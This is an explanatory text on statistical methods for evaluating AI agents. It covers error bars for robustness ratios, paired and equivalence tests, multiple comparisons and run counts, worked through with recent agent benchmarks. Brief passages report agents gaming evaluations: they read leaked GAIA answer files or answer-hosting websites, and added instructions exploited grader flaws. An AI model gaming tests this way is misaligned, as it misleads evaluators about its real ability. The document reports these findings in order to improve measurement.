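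Rewordings of one task are related to each other more like variants of one template than like tasks from one repository. A test with 12 perturbed versions of each of 25 tasks has 300 perturbed tasks, but they come from only 25 original tasks.

### The standard error of a ratio

The robustness ratio *R* = *P*/*C* contains two estimates, and both have errors. The delta method finds the standard error of such a ratio by working out how small errors in *P* and *C* affect it. If *P* is off by d*P* and *C* by d*C*, the ratio is off by about

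d*R* ≈ d*P*/*C* − *P* d*C*/*C*².

Dividing both sides by *R* gives

d*R*/*R* ≈ d*P*/*P* − d*C*/*C*,

so the relative error of the ratio is the relative error of *P* minus that of *C*. Squaring this and averaging over repeated studies gives

(SE_R/*R*)² ≈ (SE_P/*P*)² + (SE_C/*C*)² − 2*r*(SE_P/*P*)(SE_C/*C*),

where *r* is the correlation between the errors in *P* and *C*.

Suppose *P* is 0.72 and *C* is 0.80, each with a clustered standard error of 0.07, and their correlation is 0.8. The ratio *P*/*C* is 0.90. The relative errors are 0.07/0.72 = 0.097 and 0.07/0.80 = 0.088, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 1.00. Leaving out the correlation gives a standard error of 0.12 and an interval from about 0.67 to 1.13.

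The correlation is positive because both scores come from the same tasks. If the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, *P* and *C* will both be too high, and much of the error cancels in the ratio. Miller's formula for the difference between two models on the same questions contains the same kind of term. If a leaderboard prints only *P* and *C* with separate error bars, readers can't calculate the error of the ratio, because they also need the correlation or the results for each task.

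With those results, a tester can skip the correlation and calculate

*dᵢ* = *Pᵢ* − *R* × *Cᵢ*

for each task *i*, where *Pᵢ* and *Cᵢ* are the agent's perturbed and clean success rates on that task. The standard error of the ratio is the standard deviation of the *dᵢ* divided by *C*√*n*. This gives the same 0.05 in the example, and it automatically keeps all the runs on a task together.

The delta method assumes that the errors are small compared with *C*. This assumption fails for agents that solve few clean tasks, such as Qwen3.8-Max, which solved three of 25 on Toolathlon. Its clean score of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.065, so an ordinary 95% interval for *C* reaches below zero, and dividing by a number that might be zero can't give a sensible error bar for the ratio.

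### The cluster bootstrap

Resampling the data can replace the formula. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average but makes an exception for complicated estimates, such as an average of three ratios that share one clean score. For the test with 26 tasks, the cluster bootstrap works like this:

1. Put all the runs on a task in one group, including the clean runs, the perturbed runs and every rewording.
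2. Draw 26 tasks at random with replacement. Some tasks will appear two or three times and others not at all. If Yusuf's exchange comes up twice, all its runs count twice.
3. Calculate *C*, *P* and the ratio from the drawn tasks, with the same formula as for the published score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 ratios as the standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

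The tester shouldn't also resample the runs within each task. The task results already include the variation between runs, so this would count it twice. If several tasks share a template or a renamed tool, step 2 should draw templates or tools instead of tasks. *evalci* has a function that resamples whole clusters. For a capped score, it's better to bootstrap the uncapped ratio, because the cap also cuts off the upper end of the interval.

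Neither the bootstrap nor the delta method accounts for error from anything held fixed during the test. A grader that always misjudges a certain kind of answer will make the same mistake in every resample. A second grader can show how much this matters. When Karamchandani and colleagues replaced a keyword check for refusals with a language-model judge, their main estimates changed by at most 1.2 points.

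They also compared three ways of handling runs that broke down without producing a usable plan. Renaming the tools changed one model's success rate by 13.2 points when they dropped those runs, 12.0 when they counted them as failures and 13.9 when they counted them as successes. An ordinary standard error would not have included this variation.

### Small tests and scores near 1

Intervals of about two standard errors either side of a score rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works with few results by simulating 80,000 sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 pass-or-fail results with known true success rates. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 results, and less often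 with smaller sets.

The formula fails most visibly when an agent solves every task. If it solves 26 of 26 tasks with one run each, the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 1 to 1, which would mean that a 27th success was certain. A bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample also consists entirely of successes. With 26 tasks, the formula also gives intervals that extend past 1 when the score is above about 0.87 but below 1.

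Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. For *n* independent results with success rate *p*, it is

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. For 26 successes in 26 tasks, it runs from 0.87 to 1. A simple Bayesian interval that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same range. Bayesian intervals had good coverage in the simulations, though the main simulations favoured them by drawing the true rates from exactly the distribution they assume.

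The Wilson formula also assumes independent results, so a tester can't treat 130 runs on 26 tasks as *n* = 130. If all 130 succeed, the cautious choice is *n* = 26, since runs of the same task might always agree. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the bell curve were also unreliable for grouped data in small tests. They prefer a Bayesian model where each group's success rate varies around an overall rate.

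The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters as well. Qiu checked how often its 95% intervals contained the true score:

| Sources in the test | Share of intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% |
| 20 templates | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% |
| 2 repositories | 53% |
| 1 repository | 0% |

With a single source, there is nothing to resample, so Qiu estimates *ρ* from earlier results on other models or problems and widens the naive interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for pass@1 in the concentrated tests, but coverage for pass@16 was still as low as 76%. Qiu didn't test pass^*k*, which also depends on combinations of runs rather than a simple average, so an interval for it needs a separate check.

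### Clean reruns as a control

As in the exchange task, an agent can succeed on a clean run and fail on a perturbed one by chance. If it has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and the perturbation has no effect, about 16 tasks will show this pattern (100 × 0.8 × 0.2). The number in any one study could easily fall between 9 and 23.

Here are the expected counts for a harmless perturbation and for one that lowers the agent's success rate to 70%:

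| First run (clean), second run (perturbed) | No effect | Success falls to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 64 | 56 |
| Success, failure | 16 | 24 |
| Failure, success | 16 | 14 |
| Failure, failure | 4 | 6 |

In the second case, the agent's expected number of successes fell by 10, so reporting 24 "broken" tasks greatly exaggerates the harm. If we counted only the 80 tasks that the agent solved the first time, even the harmless perturbation would appear to cause a 20% loss.

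The expected number can't be calculated from accuracy alone, because an agent that always solves the same 80 tasks would show no such changes. The tester therefore has to run the clean tasks a second time and count the changes. Bjarnason and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of 1.1 points corresponds to 5.5 of the 500 tasks. If results on different tasks are independent, squaring 5.5 gives the number of tasks, about 30, that the agent would be expected to solve in one run and fail in an identical second one.

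Liu, Jiao and colleagues included such a control by running the unmodified agent twice. They found differences between −0.0012 and 0.0068, well below the gains they reported for their controller. Karamchandani and colleagues produced another by accident, when two of their renaming schemes turned out to be identical in all 203 test cases. With three runs per case, one scheme appeared to lower the success rate by 0.99 points and the other by 3.12, so the difference of about two points came from rerunning the same inputs.

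Romanou and colleagues had no such control. They split the variance in a model's results into a part from the difficulty of the questions and a part from the wording, and attribute roughly half to wording in most of the open models. They acknowledge that the wording part is an upper limit, because they ran each version of a question only once. The limit can be very loose. In a test with 15 versions of each question, their method would attribute about 93% of an agent's variance to wording even if the agent had the same 80% chance of success on every version of every question.

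The reruns should match the perturbed runs in number, harness and grader. They should also take place over the same period, with clean and perturbed runs in mixed order. If a tester collects all the clean runs one week and the perturbed runs the next, an update to the model or a busy server in the second week will look like an effect of the perturbation.

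## Deciding whether two models are tied

Model A scored 0.62 ± 0.03 and Model B scored 0.57 ± 0.03. If each "±" is one standard error and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042.

The gap of 0.05 is 1.2 standard errors. Two equally robust models would show a gap at least this large about 24% of the time; this probability is called the *p*-value. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so B could be the better model.

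If both models attempted the same tasks, however, their errors are correlated, just like those of an agent's clean and perturbed scores, and much of the shared error cancels in the subtraction. When *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks,

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* SE_A SE_B.

With *r* = 0.7, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.023 and *p* to 0.03. The interval runs from 0.004 to 0.096, which favours A. The interval excludes zero only when the correlation is above about 0.64. The leaderboard doesn't report the correlation, so readers can't tell from the two rows alone whether A is ahead.

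### Comparing the models task by task

A tester who has the results for each task can calculate the standard error of the difference between two models without knowing *r*, by subtracting B's success rate from A's on every task and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends this paired comparison because it adds precision without extra testing.

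Pairing two models' results on the same tasks helps more when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on the same 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of the gap between two models' scores from about 0.016 to 0.013, which implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between their results. Each model answered each question once. Running every task several times would usually raise the correlation, because averaging reduces the random variation that the models don't share.

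For single pass-or-fail runs, McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a set of 413 questions for legal research agents, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. If the models were equally good, each of these 91 questions would be a coin toss. The test divides the difference in counts by its standard error,

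(52 − 39)/√91 = 1.36,

which gives *p* = 0.17, so the two are statistically tied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 split their disagreements 57 to 27, and *p* is 0.001. An unpaired test on their overall scores, 38.5% and 31.2%, would give only about 0.03.

A paired test requires the tester to record which result belongs to which task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) saved individual outcomes without linking them across conditions, so it couldn't run a paired test and had to compare averages from three runs.

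The tester can also apply the cluster bootstrap to the gap between two models' robustness ratios, calculating both ratios from each draw of tasks and recording the difference. Drawing separate tasks for each model would lose the advantage of pairing.

### Why comparing error bars by eye fails

Two models can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though many readers treat overlap as a tie. Suppose two models score 0.62 and 0.555, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.581 to 0.659 and from 0.516 to 0.594. The gap of 0.065 has a standard error of 0.028, which gives a *p* of about 0.02 even without pairing.

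Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 times the standard error of one score. An unpaired test requires a gap of only 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors. A gap between these two values is therefore statistically significant even though the intervals overlap, and a positive correlation between the scores lowers the required gap further. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) warn below a chart in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that "overlapping bars are not a test."

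Bars of one standard error, which Rabanser and colleagues use, lead readers to the opposite mistake, seeing a difference where the evidence for one is weak. The bars stop overlapping once the gap between two scores exceeds two standard errors of one score, where an unpaired *p* is still 0.16. Anyone who takes them for 95% intervals will think the scores are more precise than they are. Having few runs makes this worse, because the standard error is then only a rough estimate. With five results, a bar extending one standard error either side of the average contains the true value about 63% of the time, and it would have to be 2.8 times as long to reach 95%.

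For example, a tester might evaluate two models five times each and find a standard deviation of 1.5 points for both. Error bars of one standard error extend 0.67 points either side of each average. If the averages are 1.5 points apart, the bars don't touch, but *p* is about 0.15. These bars also leave out variation between tasks.

A claim that one model is more robust than another requires a test of the difference between their losses. Comparing the *p*-values of the two losses can mislead. Suppose a perturbation lowers A's success by 6 points and B's by 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. A's loss is detectable (*p* = 0.02) and B's isn't (*p* = 0.23), but this doesn't show that A is more sensitive to the perturbation. A lost only 3 points more than B, and if the two losses have independent errors, that difference has a standard error of 3.5 and a *p*-value of 0.40. The difference is noisier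 than either loss because it contains the errors of four scores, two for each model.

### A tie doesn't prove equality

Any two agents will probably tie on a ten-task test, because such a small test can detect only very large gaps. Showing that two models are practically equal requires an equivalence test. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, this kind of test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are equal.

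The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest gap between the models that would matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, tests the claim that model A is ahead by Δ or more and the claim that model B is. If the tester can reject both claims at the 5% level, the tester can call the models equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one end of it and leaves 5% beyond that end.

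With a margin of 0.05, all four combinations of results are possible:

| Gap (standard error) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference detected? | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (0.023) | 0.004 to 0.096 | 0.012 to 0.088 | yes | no |
| 0.05 (0.042) | −0.033 to 0.133 | −0.020 to 0.120 | no | no |
| 0.01 (0.020) | −0.029 to 0.049 | −0.023 to 0.043 | no | yes |
| 0.02 (0.008) | 0.004 to 0.036 | 0.007 to 0.033 | yes | yes |

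The first two rows compare models A and B, with and without pairing. In the second row, the test was too small to decide anything. The last row describes a gap that is real but too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) comes close to this case. Its 90% interval for the difference in listeners' ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, entirely above zero but within the chosen margin of 0.25.

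Researchers often set the margin by convention. The translation study used 3 points out of 100, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of its scores. The same rule would give far too wide a margin for agents. At a success rate of 0.62, a single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of 0.49, so the margin would be almost 10 percentage points. An operator would do better to base the margin on the consequences of extra failures. If 20 extra failures in 1,000 requests would justify changing models, the margin is 0.02. If readers have different needs, a tester can report results for several margins, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does with 3, 5 and 7 points for 28 pairs of models.

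The tester should fix the margin before seeing the data, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass, but treats these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be. One replication with 33 observations could rule out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more, and the paper counts it as inconclusive. A margin can also be too wide for its purpose. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the equivalence margin and the threshold for a meaningful effect were both 5 points, so a result that passed the test could still hide an effect of almost 5 points.

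Narrower margins require more tasks. For two truly equal models to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, the standard error of the gap must be at most Δ/2.93, where Δ is the margin. With a margin of 0.02, that is about 0.007. The paired standard error for models A and B is 0.023, and reducing it to that level would take roughly 12 times as many tasks.

### Ten models make 45 pairs

A leaderboard with ten models contains 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, two or three pairs would appear to differ by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm would be about 60%, rather than the 90% for independent tests, because tests that share a model tend to give false alarms together. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, the six pairs produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26%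 for independent tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0011, which requires a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. Holm's method also compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/45, but then compares the next with 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never detects fewer differences.

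The number of tests to correct for depends on how the reader chose the comparison. A buyer who planned from the start to compare only A and B can use the paired *p*-value of 0.03 without correction. If the buyer instead noticed the gap while scanning all 45 pairs on the leaderboard, 0.03 is far too high to establish a difference. Comparing a current model with nine alternatives takes nine tests. Looking separately at three kinds of perturbation turns the 45 pairs into 135 comparisons.

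Among Mandujano Reyes's six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level before correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 did afterwards. One of those three was borderline, because under a second, equally defensible statistical model its *p*-value was 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

In *Legal Research Bench*, only two of the twelve pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard differ significantly at the 5% level, and only one of those differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. The paper concludes that the results support "tiers rather than a strict ordering". But grouping tied neighbours into tiers can mislead, because two models can each be tied with a third without being tied with each other. Among the seven models scoring between 31.2% and 20.8%, every neighbouring pair is tied, yet an unpaired test of the first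 against the last gives a *p*-value below 0.001.

An interval for each model's rank avoids this problem. It starts with intervals for every pairwise gap, widened so that all of them are likely to be correct together. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair "statistically unresolved" if its interval contains zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) then counts the resolved pairs. Among *K* models, a model's rank lies between

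1 + (number of models shown to be better) and *K* − (number of models shown to be worse).

If A is one of ten models, and none of the others is demonstrably better than A while four are demonstrably worse, A ranks somewhere from 1st to 6th. The model with the top score often has an interval like this, and several other models' intervals may also include first place.

Software such as *csranks* (2024) distinguishes rank intervals for a single model from simultaneous intervals for all models. A reader who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs simultaneous intervals, which *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found to be wider. When the same study ignored accuracy gaps of less than 2 points, rank intervals that had been clearly separate began to overlap.

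### How many runs a comparison needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the true gap has to be 2.8 times its standard error. The test itself accounts for 1.96 of this and the 80% chance for the other 0.84. If a tester evaluates each model *N* times, and single evaluations have a standard deviation of sd, the standard error of the gap is sd × √(2/*N*). Solving for *N* gives approximately

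*N* = 16 × sd²/gap².

Here *N* is the number of complete evaluations per model, each running every task once. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 evaluations per model and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. On 500 tasks, that is 9,000 and 36,000 trajectories for the two models together. With one evaluation per model, the smallest gap detectable under the rule is four standard deviations, or 6 points.

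Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often smaller comparisons give the wrong result. Each of their 584 runs gave an agent the same task of improving the code that trains a predictor of flight delays. A program scored each predictor on a million flights that the agent never saw, using the AUC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

In the main experiment, six combinations of model and harness completed 52 runs each. Their average scores fell within 0.0095 of one another, while repeated runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every set of three runs from two harnesses on the same model, the weaker combination scored higher in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the pair. By the rule above, detecting the largest differences between harnesses on a single model would take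 about 39 to 113 runs per harness.

Choosing the better model takes fewer runs than proving that it is better. If the true gap is half a standard deviation and scores follow a bell curve, the chance of a wrong choice falls like this:

| Runs per model | Chance that the weaker model is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 13 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.2% |

The rule requires 64 runs. An operator who has to pick one of two equally expensive models could reasonably stop at 13, but a researcher who wants to publish a ranking couldn't.

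Comparing methods for improving agents is harder still, because each use of a method produces a different agent. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) study seven methods that rewrite an agent's prompts, skills, memories or harness. They replace sd² in the rule with σ² + τ², where σ² is the variance from evaluating the same agent again and τ² is the variance between agents that the same method produces. Evaluating one agent many times reduces only the contribution of σ².

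Zeng and colleagues found 171 results in nine earlier papers in which a new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None included an estimate of variance. To detect a gap of that size, a tester would have to run each method about 5 times on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In Zeng and colleagues' simulation, choosing the best of four methods from one run of each was correct only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess.

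Selecting on noisy scores also inflates the winner's score. Two of the methods repeatedly kept whichever version of an agent scored best, and by the methods' own measurements the agents gained 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues evaluated the same versions again, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. A model chosen because it leads a table will therefore probably score lower in fresh runs.

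Even a gap that passes every test may not be an improvement. Some methods gained 10 to 40 points, but adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a flaw in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. Fixing the evaluations reduced the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8.

### More runs don't replace more tasks

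The rule for run counts covers only variation between runs, so it applies to ranking models on one fixed set of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that a model's lead can shrink on new data. With about 150 runs of each model, GLM-5.3 beat the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors. When they retrained the same predictors and tested them on flights from the following year, the lead fell to 0.0027, or 3.8 standard errors. Their finding that the larger model helped one harness, pi, more than another, OpenCode, did not hold up on the later flights, where the difference fell from 3.3 standard errors to 1.3.

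The choice of tasks limits how precisely a test can measure the gap between two models, as it does for a single score. Suppose model A's true advantage over model B varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the average advantage can't fall below 30/√100, or 3 points. The smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 2.8 times as large, or 8.4 points. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 1,800 tasks, and a 1-point gap about 7,100, however many times the models attempt each task.

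### Three leaders on ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Most models ran each task 45 times, with three attempts for each combination of five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%.

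Koc and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these pass rates. The "±" in their detailed results is a standard deviation over the three attempts. Combining these deviations across harnesses gives each leader a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points on the same 100 tasks. The 1.1-point gap between Astra and Sol is then about 1.7 times the standard error of the gap (*p* is about 0.1), so the leaders are tied even on these exact tasks and harnesses. Separating Astra from Sol would take eight or nine attempts per setting instead of three, and separating Astra from Fable would take about 27.

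The uncertainty is much larger for new tasks of the same kind. Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, and in all three on 48.8%. If *p* now stands for its success rate on a task, these figures are the averages of 3*p* − 3*p*² + *p*³ and of *p*³. With the average *p* of 0.625, they imply that *p* varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so Astra's score has a standard error of up to 3.8 points. A gap of 1.1 points would be detectable only if the correlation between Astra's and Sol's results were close to 0.99.

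The study does report intervals for safety, computed by resampling tasks. The share of runs that broke a safety criterion was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Astra, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the gap in pass rates between Astra and Sol were equally precise, its 95% interval would run from about −4 to 6 points. Its 90% interval would run from −3.0 to 5.2, so it would narrowly fail to show that the two models are equivalent even within 5 points.

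A buyer who prefers Sol for its price only needs to show that it isn't worse than Astra by more than an acceptable margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it uses only one end of the 90% interval. With the same assumed precision, the data rule out a shortfall of more than about 5 points. Sol's tokens cost an estimated $0.19 per run and Astra's $1.10, so some buyers would accept the risk of a shortfall up to that size.

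The order of the three also changes with the harness:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Pi | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| Codex | 64.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Claude Code | 55.4 | 63.0 | 53.2 |

Each model leads in at least one harness, but most of these leads are too small to trust. The median standard deviation over attempts was 2.0 points, so a gap within one harness has a standard error of about 1.6 points on these tasks. After a Bonferroni correction for the 15 pairs in the table, a gap has to reach 4.8 points to be significant. Only Fable's leads of 7.6 and 9.8 points in Claude Code are large enough. Astra's lead of 4.7 points over Fable in Codex is slightly too small.

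Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trails by 7.6 in Claude Code. This 11.9-point change has a standard error of about 2.3, so it is too large to be luck, at least on these 100 tasks. The near-tie in the overall averages depends on this reversal. Without Claude Code, Astra would average 64.3, Sol 63.5 and Fable 61.6, and Fable would drop from second place to third. For a buyer who has already chosen a harness, the results for that harness are more useful than the average.

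The grading rules also affect the ranking. Many tasks require the agent to name the files it used. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name their sources properly. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria for naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Sol overtook Fable. Codex rose from fourth to first among the harnesses, although the top four had been within 0.2 points of each other.

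GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the answers to 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own. In one check, it agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 individual criteria. In another, 6 of 40 unchanged submissions received both a pass and a fail when judged repeatedly. A one-point bias towards its own answers could change the order of the leading models.

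## How robust current agents have proved to be

ShellBench compared current models on unchanged tasks. Three other studies from 2026 perturbed the tasks, and success fell in all three. Their results differ on which perturbations do the most harm, and most of the differences they report between models are too small to be reliable given the number of tasks and runs.

| | Princeton study | AgentPerturb | Scientific agents |
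|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks | 165 and 26 | 25 and 25 | 620 |
| Runs per task in each condition | 5 (stated) | 1 | 3 |

### Faults, formats and rewordings

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. For the second, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

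On Princeton's leaderboard, which averages the two benchmarks, the 15 agents have these robustness ratios:

| Perturbation | Average | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Format changes in the environment | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when the wording changes. They also conclude that sensitivity to rewording is what distinguishes the models. The ranges in the table are about equally wide, but three agents account for most of the range under faults, and the other 12 score between 0.95 and 1.00.

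The agents were exposed to faults much less than to rewording. If the harness retried failed calls as the published pseudocode does, an agent saw a fault on only about 2% of its calls. Rewording changed the whole request, and in τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues also instructed the simulated customer to keep the new style in every later message.

Some rewordings may also have changed the task. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the information when it wrote them, but the protocol describes no check that it did, only cleaning up the formatting and discarding texts shorter than ten characters. In one example, a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower becomes a question about the population of Paris, which leaves the agent with two fewer steps of reasoning. A rewording that drops a detail would make a task harder, and the resulting failures would look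 like sensitivity to wording.

On GAIA, the format changes also alter the question, by putting words in lower case, adding a "please" and writing dates differently. The average ratio for format changes was still 0.95, so untidy presentation alone probably doesn't explain the larger loss from rewording.

### The June 2026 update

The first edition of the study covered 14 models released over 18 months. In June 2026, Princeton added results for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their overall reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

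Princeton also closed three leaks through which an agent could find the answers to GAIA:

- The folder that an agent could read contained a file with the correct answer.
- The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which told the agent what test it was taking.
- Several websites host copies of the answers, and agents often went straight to one of them.

Leaks like these can distort robustness as well as accuracy. An agent that looks up the answer will succeed whatever the wording, so its ratio moves towards 1. The update also fixed a missing software component that had made every task with an Excel file fail. Those tasks added nothing to either the clean or the perturbed score, so the fault did not change the ratio but reduced the number of tasks that could affect it.

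### Thirteen agents on 26 tasks

Princeton's table *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which appears to predate the update, lists 13 agents. Twelve have robustness scores between 0.91 and 0.99, and the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scores 0.85.

In the earlier example with 26 tasks, a single robustness ratio had a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging three ratios could reduce this to 0.03 at best, because they share one clean score and their errors are therefore correlated. Without pairing, the gap between two agents has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.07. The 0.08 gap between first and twelfth place is only one to two standard errors, and a reader who picks that pair out of 78 possible pairs needs much stronger evidence to conclude that the two agents differ.

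The updated scores on the same 26 tasks include some newer models. The Gemini rows come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the others come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.94 |
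| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.82 |

The 0.15 gap between the two Flash models is two to four times the same rough standard error, so the newer one is probably more robust. The four scores from 0.92 to 0.97 are tied.

These scores also seem to rest on fewer runs than the study describes. Every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task. With five runs per task, only one of those accuracies would be possible, Gemini 3.5 Flash's 80.8%. For GPT-5.2, the published ratios match 47 successes on the original tasks, 42 after format changes and 41 after rewording. Its outcome consistency of 0.795 implies a standard error of about 3.5 successes for the difference between two sets of 78 runs on the same inputs. The loss of six successes after rewording is only 1.7 times that (*p* is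 about 0.08), even if the comparison is limited to these airline tasks.

### Ten models under twelve kinds of edit

AgentPerturb found larger losses. Xu and colleagues ran each model once on every clean task and once on each of its 12 perturbed versions, always in the Codex harness.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean to perturbed | Loss in points | Toolathlon, clean to perturbed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
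| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 to 80.6 | 4.9 | 34.0 to 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 to 68.2 | 12.8 | 32.0 to 28.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 to 80.3 | 3.7 | 32.0 to 24.1 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 to 47.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 to 21.4 | 6.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 to 39.0 | 1.0 | 32.0 to 23.0 | 9.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 to 58.4 | 9.6 | 24.0 to 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 to 54.1 | 9.9 | 16.0 to 8.3 | 7.7 |
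| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 to 36.4 | 27.6 | 12.0 to 7.1 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 to 52.3 | 19.7 | 16.0 to 7.1 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 to 33.3 | 22.7 | 24.0 to 18.7 | 5.3 |

The average relative losses were 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. All 20 losses were positive, which is good evidence that the perturbations hurt performance. If the perturbations had no effect, each loss would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all 20 would be positive in about one study in a million.

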